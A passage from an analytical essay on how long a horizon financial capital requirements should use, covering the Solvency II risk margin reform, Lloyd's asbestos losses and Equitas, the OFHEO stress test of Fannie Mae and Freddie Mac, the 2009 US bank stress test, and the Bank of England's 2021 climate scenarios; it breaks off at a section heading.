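In *Quantifying the 2027 Solvency II Risk Margin Reform*, Said and Chaayra (2026) prove that the total reduction in the risk margin is between 20.83% and 60.42%, depending on when the capital falls due. The reduction was between 25% and 26% for four published examples in which the liabilities run off within eight years, and 25.7%, 33.0% and 42.8% for their own short, medium and long patterns. They held the projected capital constant, so these figures reflect only the change in the formula. The margin for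 the 70-year-old's annuity, counting only longevity risk under the standard shock, falls by 41%, from about 9,200 to 5,400.

The reduction depends on how the capital is spread over time, as well as on its average timing. If all the capital falls in year 10, the margin shrinks by 47.4%. If half falls immediately and half in year 20, the average timing is the same but the margin shrinks by 40.6%, because the floor limits how much λ reduces the later capital, and λ doesn't reduce the immediate capital at all.

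The Commission had reasons for the change beyond releasing capital. According to Said and Chaayra, the regulation that sets the new factor states that the old formula took too little account of how some risks decline over time and could count others twice. This argument fits longevity quite well. If mortality falls by 20%, the insurer immediately raises its provisions, and it would be odd to assume that an equally large surprise could follow every year for the next 30. The margin's sensitivity to interest rates, which had been a common complaint about long liabilities, also falls by 5.6% for the short pattern and 18.5% for the long one.

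The reform is harder to defend when an insurer doesn't know how long its risks will last. Said and Chaayra modelled a 40-year liability whose capital needs shrink by 15% a year on average. When the rate of decline varied independently from year to year, the old margin was 0.333 for every unit of initial capital and the new margin was 0.223. When the rate was constant but the insurer was very unsure what it was, the old margin rose by 82%, to 0.605, and the new margin rose by 55%, to 0.346. The new margin therefore responds less to this uncertainty. The factor λ also gives the least weight to bad news that arrives after more than 15 years, as most asbestos claims did.

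### How asbestos reached Lloyd's

Lloyd's is a market in which members back groups, called syndicates, that write insurance. For most of its history the members were wealthy individuals known as Names. Robey (1996) explains that a Name's liability was unlimited but did not extend to the losses of others on the same syndicate. The market needed more capacity in the 1960s, and by the end of the decade it had opened membership to anyone with sufficient resources.

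From the 1950s, Lloyd's syndicates sold liability insurance to American companies, much of it with no upper limit on claims. Some of these companies made or used asbestos. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, commonly appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in asbestos fibres. Courts allowed claims against the insurance in force at the time of exposure, so a policy that expired in 1956 could produce its first claim in 1985.

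By then, different people were responsible for it. A syndicate's business for each calendar year was a separate venture, called a year of account, with its own members. After three years, the members normally closed the year of account by paying the next year's members to take on any remaining liabilities, a transaction called reinsurance to close. They could then collect their profits and leave. A year later, the next year's members did the same, passing on the older liabilities with their own.

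Suppose an American shipyard worker inhaled fibres in 1955 and claimed in 1985. The members of the 1955 year had closed their account at the end of 1957. The liability had since passed through 28 reinsurances to close and now belonged to the members of the 1983 year, some of whom had not been born in 1955. Nobody had charged much to take it on, because the syndicate priced each transfer on the claims it knew about or expected. Each year's accounts could be an honest record of those claims and still leave out almost all of the loss.

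In the late 1980s and early 1990s, claims for asbestos, pollution and other health hazards overwhelmed many syndicates. Thousands of Names faced ruin, and many sued.

### Equitas

Lloyd's responded in September 1996 with a rescue plan called Reconstruction and Renewal. According to FindLaw's *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal* (1998), the plan was meant to end the litigation and "draw a line" under the old losses. Lloyd's moved all non-life business from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, which would pay the remaining claims and sell no new policies. About 90% of the roughly 34,000 Names involved accepted the plan.

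Equitas started with a surplus of only 5.6% of its outstanding claims (Insurance Journal, 2003), so an estimate 6% too low would have used it up. The estimates did prove too low, and by September 2000 Equitas had added £711 million to its reserves, an increase of about 8%, and held more than £9 billion. Insurance Journal (2000) attributed the pressure to more American asbestos claims than expected, and cited analysts who thought the new claims might exceed even the additional money.

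They were right to worry. Insurance Post's *Equitas adds £1.7bn ($2.4bn) to asbestos reserves* reports that Equitas made this addition to its gross reserves in a single financial year. In its report, Equitas (2001) acknowledged a weaker balance sheet and said that "the uncertainties facing Equitas are greater than ever". It could not promise the Names that they were free of the risks from their old underwriting, because policyholders could still claim against them if Equitas ran out of money.

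Equitas's surplus fell from £679 million in March 2002 to £527 million a year later, partly because of falling share prices. The following year, Equitas added £296 million to its asbestos reserves, bringing them to £2.8 billion, and its surplus fell to £460 million (PropertyCasualty360, *Lloyd's Reinsurer Equitas Reports Surplus Decline*, 2004). Equitas never failed, and in 2007 a subsidiary of the American conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway took over the reinsurance of its liabilities.

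Equitas had specialist staff, a single task and a steady supply of new claims, yet it was still revising its estimates upwards eight years after it opened. So insurers cannot reliably estimate a liability as soon as claims data arrives. The first claims show that a loss exists, but insurers can infer little from them about how many people will eventually fall ill, how many of them will sue and what juries will award.

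### When the evidence arrives

Insurers that sell annuities and insurers that cover asbestos manufacturers are both bound by contracts they signed long ago, but annuity insurers can learn more from each year's results while they can still act on them. Some annuity customers die every year, starting with the first, and national statistics cover hundreds of thousands of other deaths. If death rates are falling faster than an insurer assumed, it can see this after a few years, when most of the payments are still ahead and the original capital is still in the business.

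A syndicate could have sold the same policy every year for 30 years before the first asbestos claim arrived. Even if it had then stopped at once, it would still have faced another 30 years of claims on the policies already sold, so it was in effect committed to the losses before any appeared in its accounts. The profits from those policies had gone to members who had since left or died.

The error in an annuity insurer's estimates is also limited, because each contract pays one claimant a fixed amount each year and only the number of years is uncertain. A liability policy for a manufacturer could lead to any number of claimants, with courts deciding how much each received and which policies had to pay. Improving a forecast of one variable is much easier than estimating several that depend on each other and on future court rulings.

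Doctors had linked asbestos to lung disease decades before the claims reached Lloyd's. But the evidence was in medical journals and factory inspections, and underwriters based their reserves mainly on claims. An annual capital test built from the same claims data would also have left out that evidence. In 1960, the asbestos reserve was close to zero and nothing was about to change it, so its plausible change over the next year was also close to zero.

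### Capital to ultimate

Lloyd's *Member Capital Guidance* (2026) sets out two ways in which syndicates must now calculate capital. The one-year requirement is the regulator's usual 99.5% test. The ultimate requirement covers all adverse movement in claims over the lifetime of the liabilities, including those from business planned for the coming year, at the same one-in-200 level. Lloyd's uses the ultimate figure, plus an uplift of currently 35%, to decide how much capital members must provide.

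The structure of the Lloyd's market probably explains the choice. Members still join for particular years of account, and their share of a syndicate can change from year to year. If they provided only enough capital for twelve months, a deterioration in the fourth year might fall on people who had no part in writing the policies. Lloyd's therefore has more reason to collect the money at the beginning than an ordinary insurance company, which can reasonably plan to top up its capital each year because it will still be there to do so.

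The two requirements can differ greatly. Suppose a syndicate's estimate of its final claims will move by independent, normally distributed amounts over the next six years, with standard deviations of 10, 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 million. The one-year requirement covers only the first of these movements, so it is 26 million. The ultimate requirement covers all six, so it is 39 million, or 53 million after the uplift. The gap is much wider for a slower liability. If the estimate moves by about 1 million a year for 24 years and by about 30 million in the 25th, the one-year requirement is under 3 million and the ultimate requirement is 78 million.

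Lloyd's (2026) checks this relationship in its capital return. A warning appears if a syndicate's one-year figure exceeds its ultimate figure, after subtracting expected claims on policies it has agreed to write but that haven't started. The ultimate figure should normally include any loss that could emerge within a year, so a higher one-year figure suggests a mistake.

Lloyd's experience weakens the European actuaries' argument that a longer horizon would mean redesigning Solvency II. Lloyd's calculates a lifetime requirement alongside the regulatory one, and already includes expected profits when it calculates members' capital. Calculating a lifetime requirement for one year's policies is easier than projecting an insurer's whole business to 2100, because those policies are known and most belong to classes with a long claims history.

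But a longer horizon alone would not have revealed the asbestos liability. In the slow example, the 78 million depends almost entirely on the movement in year 25, which somebody has to put into the model. An underwriter in 1955 who knew only the claims record would have entered nothing for that year and got much the same answer from both methods. An ultimate requirement would have been more useful in the early 1980s, when the first claims had arrived and syndicates were still passing old years to new members at prices that assumed few more would follow. To hold the right amount of capital any earlier, underwriters would have had to use the medical evidence to estimate claims that nobody had yet made.

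## Two United States stress tests that set capital: mortgage companies and banks

Lloyd's asks its members for enough capital to cover their policies until the last claim is paid. From 2002 to 2008 the United States applied a similarly long horizon to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies with public charters that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them. Each had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of heavy defaults and extreme interest rates. According to figures published at the time, both met this requirement in every quarter, but the government had to take control of them in September 2008.

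In the spring of 2009, supervisors tested the 19 largest American banks over a horizon of only two years and told ten of them to raise more capital. This test has a far better reputation than the one for mortgage companies, and climate scenario exercises and some proposals for AI have borrowed from it.

### A ten-year stress test written into law

In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The U.S. Code's *Risk-based capital levels* fixed much of the scenario. The test had to assume that mortgages throughout the country would default at rates "reasonably related" to the worst that any region with at least 5% of the population had experienced over two years or more. OFHEO had to run the test once with rising interest rates and once with falling ones, and use whichever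 result required more capital. It then had to add 30% for management and operations risk, which includes faulty systems and accounts.

OFHEO took almost a decade to work out the details. Its *Risk-Based Capital* (2001) identifies loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984 as the worst regional experience. Within ten years 14.9% of these loans had defaulted. The average loss on a defaulted loan was 63.3%, so the loss across all the loans was 9.4%. For house prices, OFHEO used their path in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993.

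In the interest-rate scenarios, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds moved for a year and then stayed at its new level for nine more years. It could not rise above 175% or fall below 50% of its average over the previous nine months. For the test of March 2008 this average was about 4.2%, so the yield rose to 7.38% in one scenario and fell to 2.11% in the other.

OFHEO's model projected each company's income and losses over the ten years and calculated the smallest amount of starting capital that would keep its capital above zero throughout. Suppose a company guarantees 100 billion of mortgages for a fee of 0.2% a year. As borrowers repay, the balance averages 50 billion over the decade, so the fees come to 1 billion. If defaults cost 1.2 billion, the company needs 0.2 billion of capital, or 0.26 billion with the 30% addition. If they cost 2.4 billion, it needs 1.4 billion, or 1.82 billion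 with the addition. Doubling the losses multiplies the requirement by seven because the fees cover most of the smaller loss but less than half of the larger one. A moderate error in forecasting defaults can therefore cause a very large error in the capital requirement.

The 30% addition has a related weakness because it is a percentage of the stress result. A company whose mortgages look safe needs hardly any capital against its own mismanagement, even if its accounts are a mess. OFHEO had to impose a separate surcharge on Freddie Mac in 2004 and on Fannie Mae in 2005, after accounting problems at both.

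The law also required OFHEO to assume that the companies would take on no new business beyond what they had already agreed to. The test therefore measured whether the companies could survive the decade on their existing mortgages, much like an insurer's run-off calculation.

### Passing until the end

The companies also had to meet a simpler minimum of 2.5% of their assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed, however risky these were. This minimum was usually stricter than the stress test. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) show in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that Freddie Mac's stress-test requirement stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum was between 3% and 4.5%. The ten-year test therefore had little influence on how much capital the company held.

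It did, however, provide reassurance. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company meeting the new standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

OFHEO (2008) published its last results on 9 June 2008, for the end of March. Its successor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), calculated the June figures. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

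| Date | Fannie Mae: required | Fannie Mae: held | Freddie Mac: required | Freddie Mac: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2007 | 24.7 | 48.7 | 14.1 | 40.9 |
| 31 March 2008 | 23.1 | 47.7 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| 30 June 2008 | 36.3 | 55.6 | 20.1 | 42.9 |

Freddie Mac's requirement fell by $6 billion in the second quarter of 2008, in the middle of the housing crash. On 22 August, FHFA wrote to Freddie Mac proposing to classify it as "adequately capitalized" (Dickerson, 2008). Just over two weeks later, FHFA put both companies into conservatorship, taking over their management.

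FHFA then used its discretion to classify both companies as undercapitalized as of 30 June, although by its own calculations they had met every requirement on that date. It said, among other reasons, that they could no longer raise capital or borrow on normal terms, and that a growing share of their core capital consisted of intangible assets. Some of the capital in the table may therefore have been of little use for paying losses.

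From 2008 to 2010 the companies lost $232 billion of capital, according to Frame and colleagues. This was six times the capital the test had required at the end of 2007 and more than two and a half times what the companies had held. Some of the losses came from later loans, which the test was not meant to cover, but those loans are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. The Treasury eventually provided $187.5 billion.

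### Rerunning the test

Frame and colleagues reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO estimated its equations for defaults and early repayments from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated them or added a variable while the rule was in force.

Frame and colleagues first gave the model the house prices and interest rates that actually followed, to separate the model's faults from those of the scenario. Even with these inputs, the model predicted at the end of 2007 that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years, when the true figure was about 2%. For 2008, the prediction was again about 0.5% and the true figure was 2.5%.

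One reason was that the effect of a small deposit had grown. In data from before 2000, borrowers with loans above 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those with loans below 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008 they were 16 times as likely, but OFHEO's model kept the old relationship.

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the equations every quarter using the latest seven years of data, which roughly halved the errors after 2006. In a third version they added credit scores, the quality of loan documentation, local unemployment and county-level house prices. Unemployment and local prices improved the forecasts most. Credit scores and documentation made little difference, which is somewhat surprising because people often blame careless lending for the crash, but the credit scores of the companies' new borrowers had fallen only slightly.

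Their data did not include losses, so they used OFHEO's formulas to convert the default forecasts into losses under OFHEO's official scenario. The table shows these losses, minus fee income, as a percentage of the outstanding mortgages.

| Version of the model | Estimated net loss at the time of the takeover | First quarter in which the loss exceeded the 0.45% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
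| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.70% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.70% | Second quarter of 2007 |

The two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in June 2008. If three-quarters of these were 30-year fixed-rate loans, the estimates are roughly $20 billion, $66 billion and $144 billion. The companies actually lost $181 billion on their guarantees of single-family mortgages from 2008 to 2010. The comparison is rough, because the $181 billion includes other types of loan and the estimates assume a smaller fall in house prices than occurred. Even so, the original model's estimate of $20 billion was about one-ninth of the actual loss.

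OFHEO's scenario was also milder than the actual fall in house prices. In the scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before they started to fall, and the total fall from the peak was 11%. After 2006, American house prices fell by 18%, with no such delay. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the scenario's early price rise protected the newest loans when they were most at risk. When Frame and colleagues substituted the real path of prices, all three versions of the model exceeded the minimum between three quarters and a year earlier. The best version did so in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

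They do not think the size of the fall discredits the test. No national index had recorded such a fall before, and a scenario harsh enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saved. The ten quarters of rising prices are harder to defend. OFHEO had copied the timing of one regional downturn along with its severity, and the law did not require this.

### The loans that the test left out

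Even with the best model and the real crash as its scenario, the test suggested that the companies were well capitalised until 2006. Taken literally, it implied that they could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the test's assumption that the companies would take on no new business. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

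OFHEO had a serious reason to leave out future loans, because it would have had to guess how many the companies would buy and how risky these would be. In 2002 Congress's audit office advised against including them because the guesses would be "inherently speculative". But assuming no new loans is also a guess, and a poor one for a company that buys mortgages every day. Lloyd's compromises by including the business planned for the coming year in its lifetime requirement. OFHEO had legal authority to add new business from September 2005, just before the companies began to buy the worst loans, but it kept assuming there would be none.

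An accurate warning in 2006 would also have caused problems. The companies would have had to raise a great deal of capital quickly, charge higher fees or buy fewer mortgages, which could have reduced mortgage lending and made the crash worse. The improved requirement would have jumped from zero to a large amount within a few quarters, much as the value at risk jumped in year 13 of the earlier example. Frame and colleagues would prefer a test whose capital requirement is higher in good years and changes less over time.

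### Why the model stayed the same

The law required OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for an outsider to run it. "The model can't be a black box," its acting director told Congress in 1999. Publishing the test let the companies plan ahead and investors check the results. But once OFHEO had published every equation and parameter, it had to hold a formal public consultation to change any of them. The companies could also see which risks the model missed and take more of them.

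Politics also made changes harder. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year, and after it investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, its initial 2005 budget was conditional on replacing its director. OFHEO therefore had good reason not to propose changes that would cost the companies money.

OFHEO eventually corrected part of the rule. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital Regulation* (2008) explains that the formulas for losses on defaulted loans had been recording profits on some foreclosures. The correction would have raised Fannie Mae's requirement at the end of 2006 from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion and Freddie Mac's from $15.3 billion to $20.7 billion, although both would still have passed. Fannie Mae objected that it had actually made money on a minority of foreclosed loans. Mortgage insurers asked OFHEO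 to go further and distinguish subprime loans from safer ones, but OFHEO said this was outside the scope of the change.

The consultation closed in March 2008 and the correction took effect on 25 June, less than three months before the takeover. The law made the model slow to change, but the procedure took only months, and OFHEO had been running the test since 2002. The companies' political power seems a better explanation for why OFHEO left its default equations unchanged for so long.

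### The 2009 bank test

The Treasury announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program in February 2009, during the financial crisis. It covered the 19 American bank holding companies with more than $100 billion of assets. In his *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said these companies held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. More than 150 examiners, economists and other specialists worked on the assessment.

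Supervisors estimated each bank's losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under an ordinary forecast and a more adverse scenario. In the adverse scenario, house prices fell by 22% in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next. Supervisors projected that the banks would lose about $600 billion over the two years under that scenario.

The Federal Reserve explained in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that the capital was meant to let banks absorb losses and continue lending, so the pass mark was much stricter than the one for the mortgage companies. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only had to keep their capital above zero. A bank had to finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital, which includes preferred shares, of at least 6% of its risk-weighted assets, and common equity of at least 4%.

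Nearly all the banks met the first standard. According to the official summary quoted in *Bank Stress Test Results Released* (2009), ten of them relied too heavily on "capital other than common equity". Common equity takes losses first, and investors trusted it most during the crisis. Supervisors told these ten banks to raise about $75 billion of common equity, after allowing for steps they had already taken. By November 2009, their common equity had increased by more than $77 billion (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2009).

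Supervisors published the estimated losses and the shortfall for each bank on 7 May 2009. The Treasury promised to provide capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough from private investors. It described this money "as a bridge to private capital in the future" (quoted in *Banks' Stress Test*, 2009).

### Whether it restored confidence

The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas said the results helped increase public confidence in the banking system. Frame and colleagues also report that people widely regarded the test as credible and thought it had reduced uncertainty about the banks. But two of their three sources for this are speeches by Bernanke and Daniel Tarullo, who were both at the Federal Reserve and so had reason to think well of its test.

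Their third source, a study of bank share prices by Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2014), is better evidence. It found that investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost more value when the results came out. The Treasury's promise applied to all 19 banks, so it can't easily explain why their shares reacted differently. Investors do seem to have learned something new from the published figures.

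It is much less clear that the figures ended the panic. Frame and colleagues call the Treasury's promise "critical" to the test's credibility and success. An investor who bought new shares in a weak bank in May 2009 knew that the government would fill any remaining gap, and might have bought them without the test. Bank shares had also been recovering since early March, two months before the results. Every large bank had both the test and the promise, so no comparison could separate their effects.

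The promise probably also made supervisors more honest about shortfalls. Without money to fill the gap, publishing a large shortfall could have started a run on the bank, so supervisors would have been tempted to understate it.

### What decided the outcomes

The ten-year test failed because OFHEO used old equations and a mild scenario, and left out the loans that did the most damage. Its pass mark was also too low, because investors stop lending to a company before its capital reaches zero. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost access to normal funding while they still had billions of dollars more capital than the rule required. The length of the horizon caused none of these problems, and a two-year version would have been even worse because it would have ended before house prices began to fall.

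A two-year scenario was enough for the banks because the losses had already started. Supervisors in 2009 knew what kind of disaster they faced and had current figures for each bank. They still misjudged unemployment, which averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in their adverse scenario, and house prices, which fell by far less than the scenario's 22%. The banks had enough capital to absorb errors of this size, and the Treasury backed them.

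The 2009 test is weak evidence that a short-horizon test can detect a slow-onset risk, because it took place more than two years after American house prices had begun to fall and measured damage that was already visible. A supervisor running the same test in 2005 would have had to choose between a mild scenario and one that most bankers would have called absurd.

The Federal Reserve has faced this choice regularly since it began testing banks every year over a nine-quarter horizon. In most years there is no crisis to justify a severe scenario. Frame and colleagues warned in 2015 that the largest banks had studied the mortgage companies' political methods and were spending heavily on political efforts of their own.

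## The Bank of England's climate scenarios and its decision on time horizons

In June 2021 the Bank of England asked the largest British banks and insurers to estimate what climate change could cost them over the next 30 years. It published the results in May 2022 but did not use them to set capital requirements. In March 2023 it concluded that these requirements should keep their one-year horizon for both banks and insurers. EIOPA had already recommended the same for European insurers.

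### Three scenarios and a fixed balance sheet

The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) lists the participants as seven banks and building societies, five life insurers, five British general insurers, the American insurer AIG and ten syndicates at Lloyd's. The banks provided about 70% of British bank lending to households and businesses, and the life insurers held about 65% of their market's assets.

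The Bank adapted its scenarios from those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors. According to the Bank's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario*, the NGFS scenarios give supervisors a common starting point for analysing climate risks. In Early Action, governments start tightening climate policy immediately, and the carbon price rises from about $30 a tonne to just under $900 by 2050. In Late Action, they wait ten years and then act abruptly, which pushes Britain into a recession with 8.5% unemployment. Both reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050 and limit warming to 1.8°C by then. In No Additional Action, governments adopt no new climate policies and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050.

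Climate scientists expected warming to reach 3.3°C only later in the century, even without new policies. The Bank of England brought forward conditions that could occur between 2050 and 2080, and chose a temperature path hotter than 90% of the projections. Without these changes, even a 30-year horizon would have ended before the worst physical damage.

Each participant estimated how each scenario would affect its balance sheet from the end of 2020. Banks estimated how many of their loans would go bad. They also assessed how each of their largest corporate customers would cope with a higher carbon price and whether it had a credible plan to cut its emissions. Insurers revalued their investments, and general insurers also estimated how much more they would pay in claims for floods and storms. Participants then described how they would respond, for example by lending less to oil producers or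 raising premiums. In a separate exercise, general insurers considered seven hypothetical climate lawsuits and estimated how many of their policies might have to pay out.

The balance sheets stayed fixed for all 30 years, so a bank had to assume it kept the loans it held in 2020. This assumption made the results easier to interpret and separated the size of the risk from the firm's response to it. The Bank of England thought it probably overstated the losses, because real firms would reduce their exposure over that time.

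A fixed balance sheet overstates losses only if a firm's future business is safer than its present business. OFHEO's assumption that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would buy no new mortgages understated losses, because the companies went on to buy worse ones. Even in the Bank's exercise, the fixed balance sheet lowered some of the later losses, because the riskiest consumer borrowers defaulted early and no new borrowers replaced them.

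### What the banks and insurers reported

The table shows the main results. The £85 billion and £55 billion are rough figures derived from percentages that the Bank published.

| Scenario | Warming by 2050 | Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Banks' extra credit losses over 30 years | Fall in the value of insurers' investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Action | 1.8°C | Just under $900 | About £85 billion | 8% |
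| Late Action | 1.8°C | Over $1,000 | About £110 billion | 11% |
| No Additional Action | 3.3°C | About $30 | About £55 billion | 15% |

The losses averaged 10–15% of the participants' annual profits. The Bank of England concluded that banks and insurers could bear the cost of a transition to net zero without substantial damage to their capital.

In the Late Action scenario, about 40% of the banks' extra losses, or £44 billion, came in the first five years of the transition. That is nearly £9 billion a year, compared with an average of less than £4 billion a year over the whole scenario. A bank that spread the total evenly over 30 years would seriously underestimate its losses in the worst years, the years that an annual capital requirement has to cover.

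Insurers could pass on much of their loss. Life insurers' investments fell by about £200 billion in the No Additional Action scenario, but policyholders and other features of the balance sheet absorbed about 90% of the loss. General insurers expected their average annual losses to rise by about 50% in Britain and 70% in the United States, and planned to raise premiums or offer less cover. About 7% of the British households they insured could be left without insurance. Banks in turn expected to lend less against the properties most at risk. The exercise supported Carney's point that insurers can protect themselves from a slow-onset risk by leaving it with their customers.

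### A tenfold disagreement

Participants often disagreed about likely losses on the same companies. About one-fifth of the banks' most significant corporate exposures were to customers they shared with another participant. For these shared customers, the highest loss estimates were on average about ten times the lowest. The Bank of England recalculated the losses on shared customers in the Early Action scenario, first using the lowest loss rate any bank had given for each customer and then the highest. The totals were 0.21 and 2.31 times what the banks had reported.

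The banks all used the same scenarios, so they shared the same assumptions about climate policy and the weather. Their projected losses differed partly because they disagreed about whether customers would carry out their transition plans and because they had made different types of loan. Many of these differences cancelled out in larger portfolios. The highest overall loss rate on corporate lending was typically about twice the lowest.

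However, some errors did not cancel out. Most participants relied on models from outside suppliers, and many could not adjust them to match the Bank's scenarios. General insurers that could adjust their models typically estimated significantly higher losses. When the Bank's staff used more conservative assumptions, the increase in British insurance losses was up to four times as large as the insurers had projected. The staff also thought that, in the two more severe scenarios, life insurers' investment losses could be about 50% higher than reported.

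### Why the results did not set capital

The Bank of England said it would not use the exercise to set capital requirements, because it was still studying whether the capital rules needed to change. The exercise was also poorly suited to this purpose. It omitted banks' trading losses and most of the effect on the risk weights that determine their capital requirements. It did not try to measure the full impact on income and capital, and it had no pass mark.

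A supervisor could not easily have turned the results into a capital requirement. To cover the banks' extra losses in the Late Action scenario, the requirement would be £110 billion for all 30 years, £44 billion for the worst five, or about £9 billion for one of those five. These figures do not account for the profits the banks would earn in the meantime. They also depend on a scenario with no stated probability and on loan estimates that differ widely between banks.

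The Bank later added that fixed balance sheets were unsuitable for setting capital because firms could act to reduce their risks. But if firms were allowed to change their balance sheets, a bank could meet a 30-year requirement by promising to sell its riskiest loans in year 5, and the supervisor would have to judge whether it could find a buyer.

### Capability gaps and regime gaps

The Bank of England (2023) published its conclusions the following March in a report on climate risks and capital rules. It divided the problem into "capability gaps" and "regime gaps". A firm has a capability gap if it lacks the data or models to measure a risk. A regime gap exists if the design of the capital rules leaves the risk out, for example because the rules rely on historical data or look only a year ahead.

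For example, a bank that holds a mortgage on a house without knowing the house's energy rating has a capability gap. It closes the gap if it learns that the house has the worst rating and that new regulations could make it unsellable in 2035. But a rule that covers only the next twelve months may still require no extra capital, which is a regime gap.

The Bank admitted that, because of these gaps, it was uncertain whether banks and insurers had enough capital for future climate losses. It decided to work first on capability gaps. This order is reasonable, because a supervisor needs decent data to design a good rule. But it could delay a decision for a long time, since the evidence for a regime gap must come mostly from firms that cannot yet measure the risk. The Bank accepted that some gaps would remain for years and that regulators would have to judge risks they could not quantify.

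The Bank found insufficient justification for changing the time horizon, and said that most of the research it received and most speakers at its conference agreed. This support is weak, because the Bank also reported that only a fraction of the more than 60 submissions directly addressed its questions about gaps in the capital rules.

Supporters of a longer horizon argued that climate risk does not rise and fall with the economic cycle, and that firms might already have too little capital for it. They wanted to avoid a capital requirement that stays low for years and then jumps. They also argued that recognising the risk earlier would give firms a reason to reduce it. The Bank disagreed for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

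#### The time needed to raise capital

The Bank of England saw no clear reason why firms would need longer to raise new capital after a climate loss than after any other loss.

This is a strong argument when losses are spread over time. Suppose a bank normally earns £10 billion a year and climate change reduces this by 15%. The bank forgoes £45 billion in earnings over 30 years, but it still earns £8.5 billion a year and never has to use its capital. The climate losses matter more in a recession. If a recession costs the bank £18 billion in one year, its capital falls by £9.5 billion instead of £8 billion. It would be sensible for the bank to hold somewhat more capital, but the increase would be far less than £45 billion.

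The argument is weaker for a sudden transition like Late Action, which would hit every bank at once. Investors might hesitate to provide new capital if they thought some of the banks' customers would never recover. A one-year horizon relies on somebody providing the money when many banks need it at the same time, as the US Treasury promised to do in 2009.

#### Valuations that look ahead

The Bank of England argued that one-year rules already reflect the more distant future through asset prices, credit ratings and accounting. Under IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, banks set aside money for expected loan losses before borrowers default. Insurers revalue payments that may be 30 to 50 years away. Better information about climate change should therefore affect firms' capital before the losses occur.

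Revaluation worked well for annuities but is less reliable here. Under IFRS 9, lenders count only losses from defaults possible within the next twelve months until a loan's credit risk has increased significantly. A mortgage on a house that may become unsellable in 2040 can therefore look sound today. Insurers' longest liabilities are mostly in life insurance and pensions, where physical climate risk is probably less important, while flood policies usually last a year.

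Credit ratings may also change too late. Insurers that sell annuities can use the matching adjustment, which shields them from falls in the price of their bonds as long as the bonds' ratings don't change. The Bank acknowledged that if climate change makes a bond riskier but its rating stays the same, the insurer's benefit from the adjustment could be too large.

The Bank's own exercise counts against this argument. In the Late Action scenario, it assumed that financial markets would not anticipate the change in climate policy, so asset prices fell only when the policy changed. That assumption was plausible for a severe scenario, but it means that revaluation would have given banks no warning in the case where they most needed one.

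#### Longer tests that already exist

Bank stress tests often cover three to five years, and firms are supposed to consider longer adverse scenarios when they assess their own capital needs. The Bank of England thought these tools reduced the need for a longer formal horizon.

They may do so eventually, but in the same report the Bank said that firms' scenario analysis was not yet good enough to help them set their own capital or make wider decisions. Only about half of the insurers in the 2021 exercise had included climate scenarios in their own risk and solvency assessments. The Bank's insurance stress test does not affect capital requirements, unlike its test for banks.

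The Bank suggested testing a firm's resilience in a particular future year, which is a useful alternative to a longer horizon. A three-year stress test could start in 2035, when flood damage or a carbon tax might be much higher, and test whether a bank would survive until 2038. This would give warning of a sudden rise in losses without requiring the bank to hold capital now against every loss between today and 2038. The supervisor would still have to guess what the bank's balance sheet will look like in 2035 and decide what the bank should do now if it fails the test.

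#### The cost of starting early

A longer horizon would generally raise capital requirements. The Bank of England warned that this could lead insurers to withdraw cover and could have unintended consequences for the transition to net zero.

Whether it is worth building up capital early depends heavily on how likely the loss is. Suppose a bank will need an extra £10 billion of capital in ten years if a new climate policy arrives. It could add £1 billion at the end of each year, starting now. If each billion costs 6% a year to hold, the early capital costs £2.7 billion over the decade. This is worthwhile if the policy is certain and raising £10 billion at once would do more than £2.7 billion of damage. If the policy has only a one-in-four chance of arriving, the damage avoided would have to exceed £10.8 billion, which is more than the capital itself. Early capital could still be worthwhile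 if the alternative was a failed bank, but the supervisor would need some idea of both the policy's probability and the damage avoided.

The warning about insurance is less persuasive. General insurers expected to raise premiums and reduce cover in the No Additional Action scenario even without a change to the capital rules. Extra capital requirements could bring this forward, which would hurt households sooner but also give them and the government more time to build flood defences or move.

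#### Errors that grow with distance

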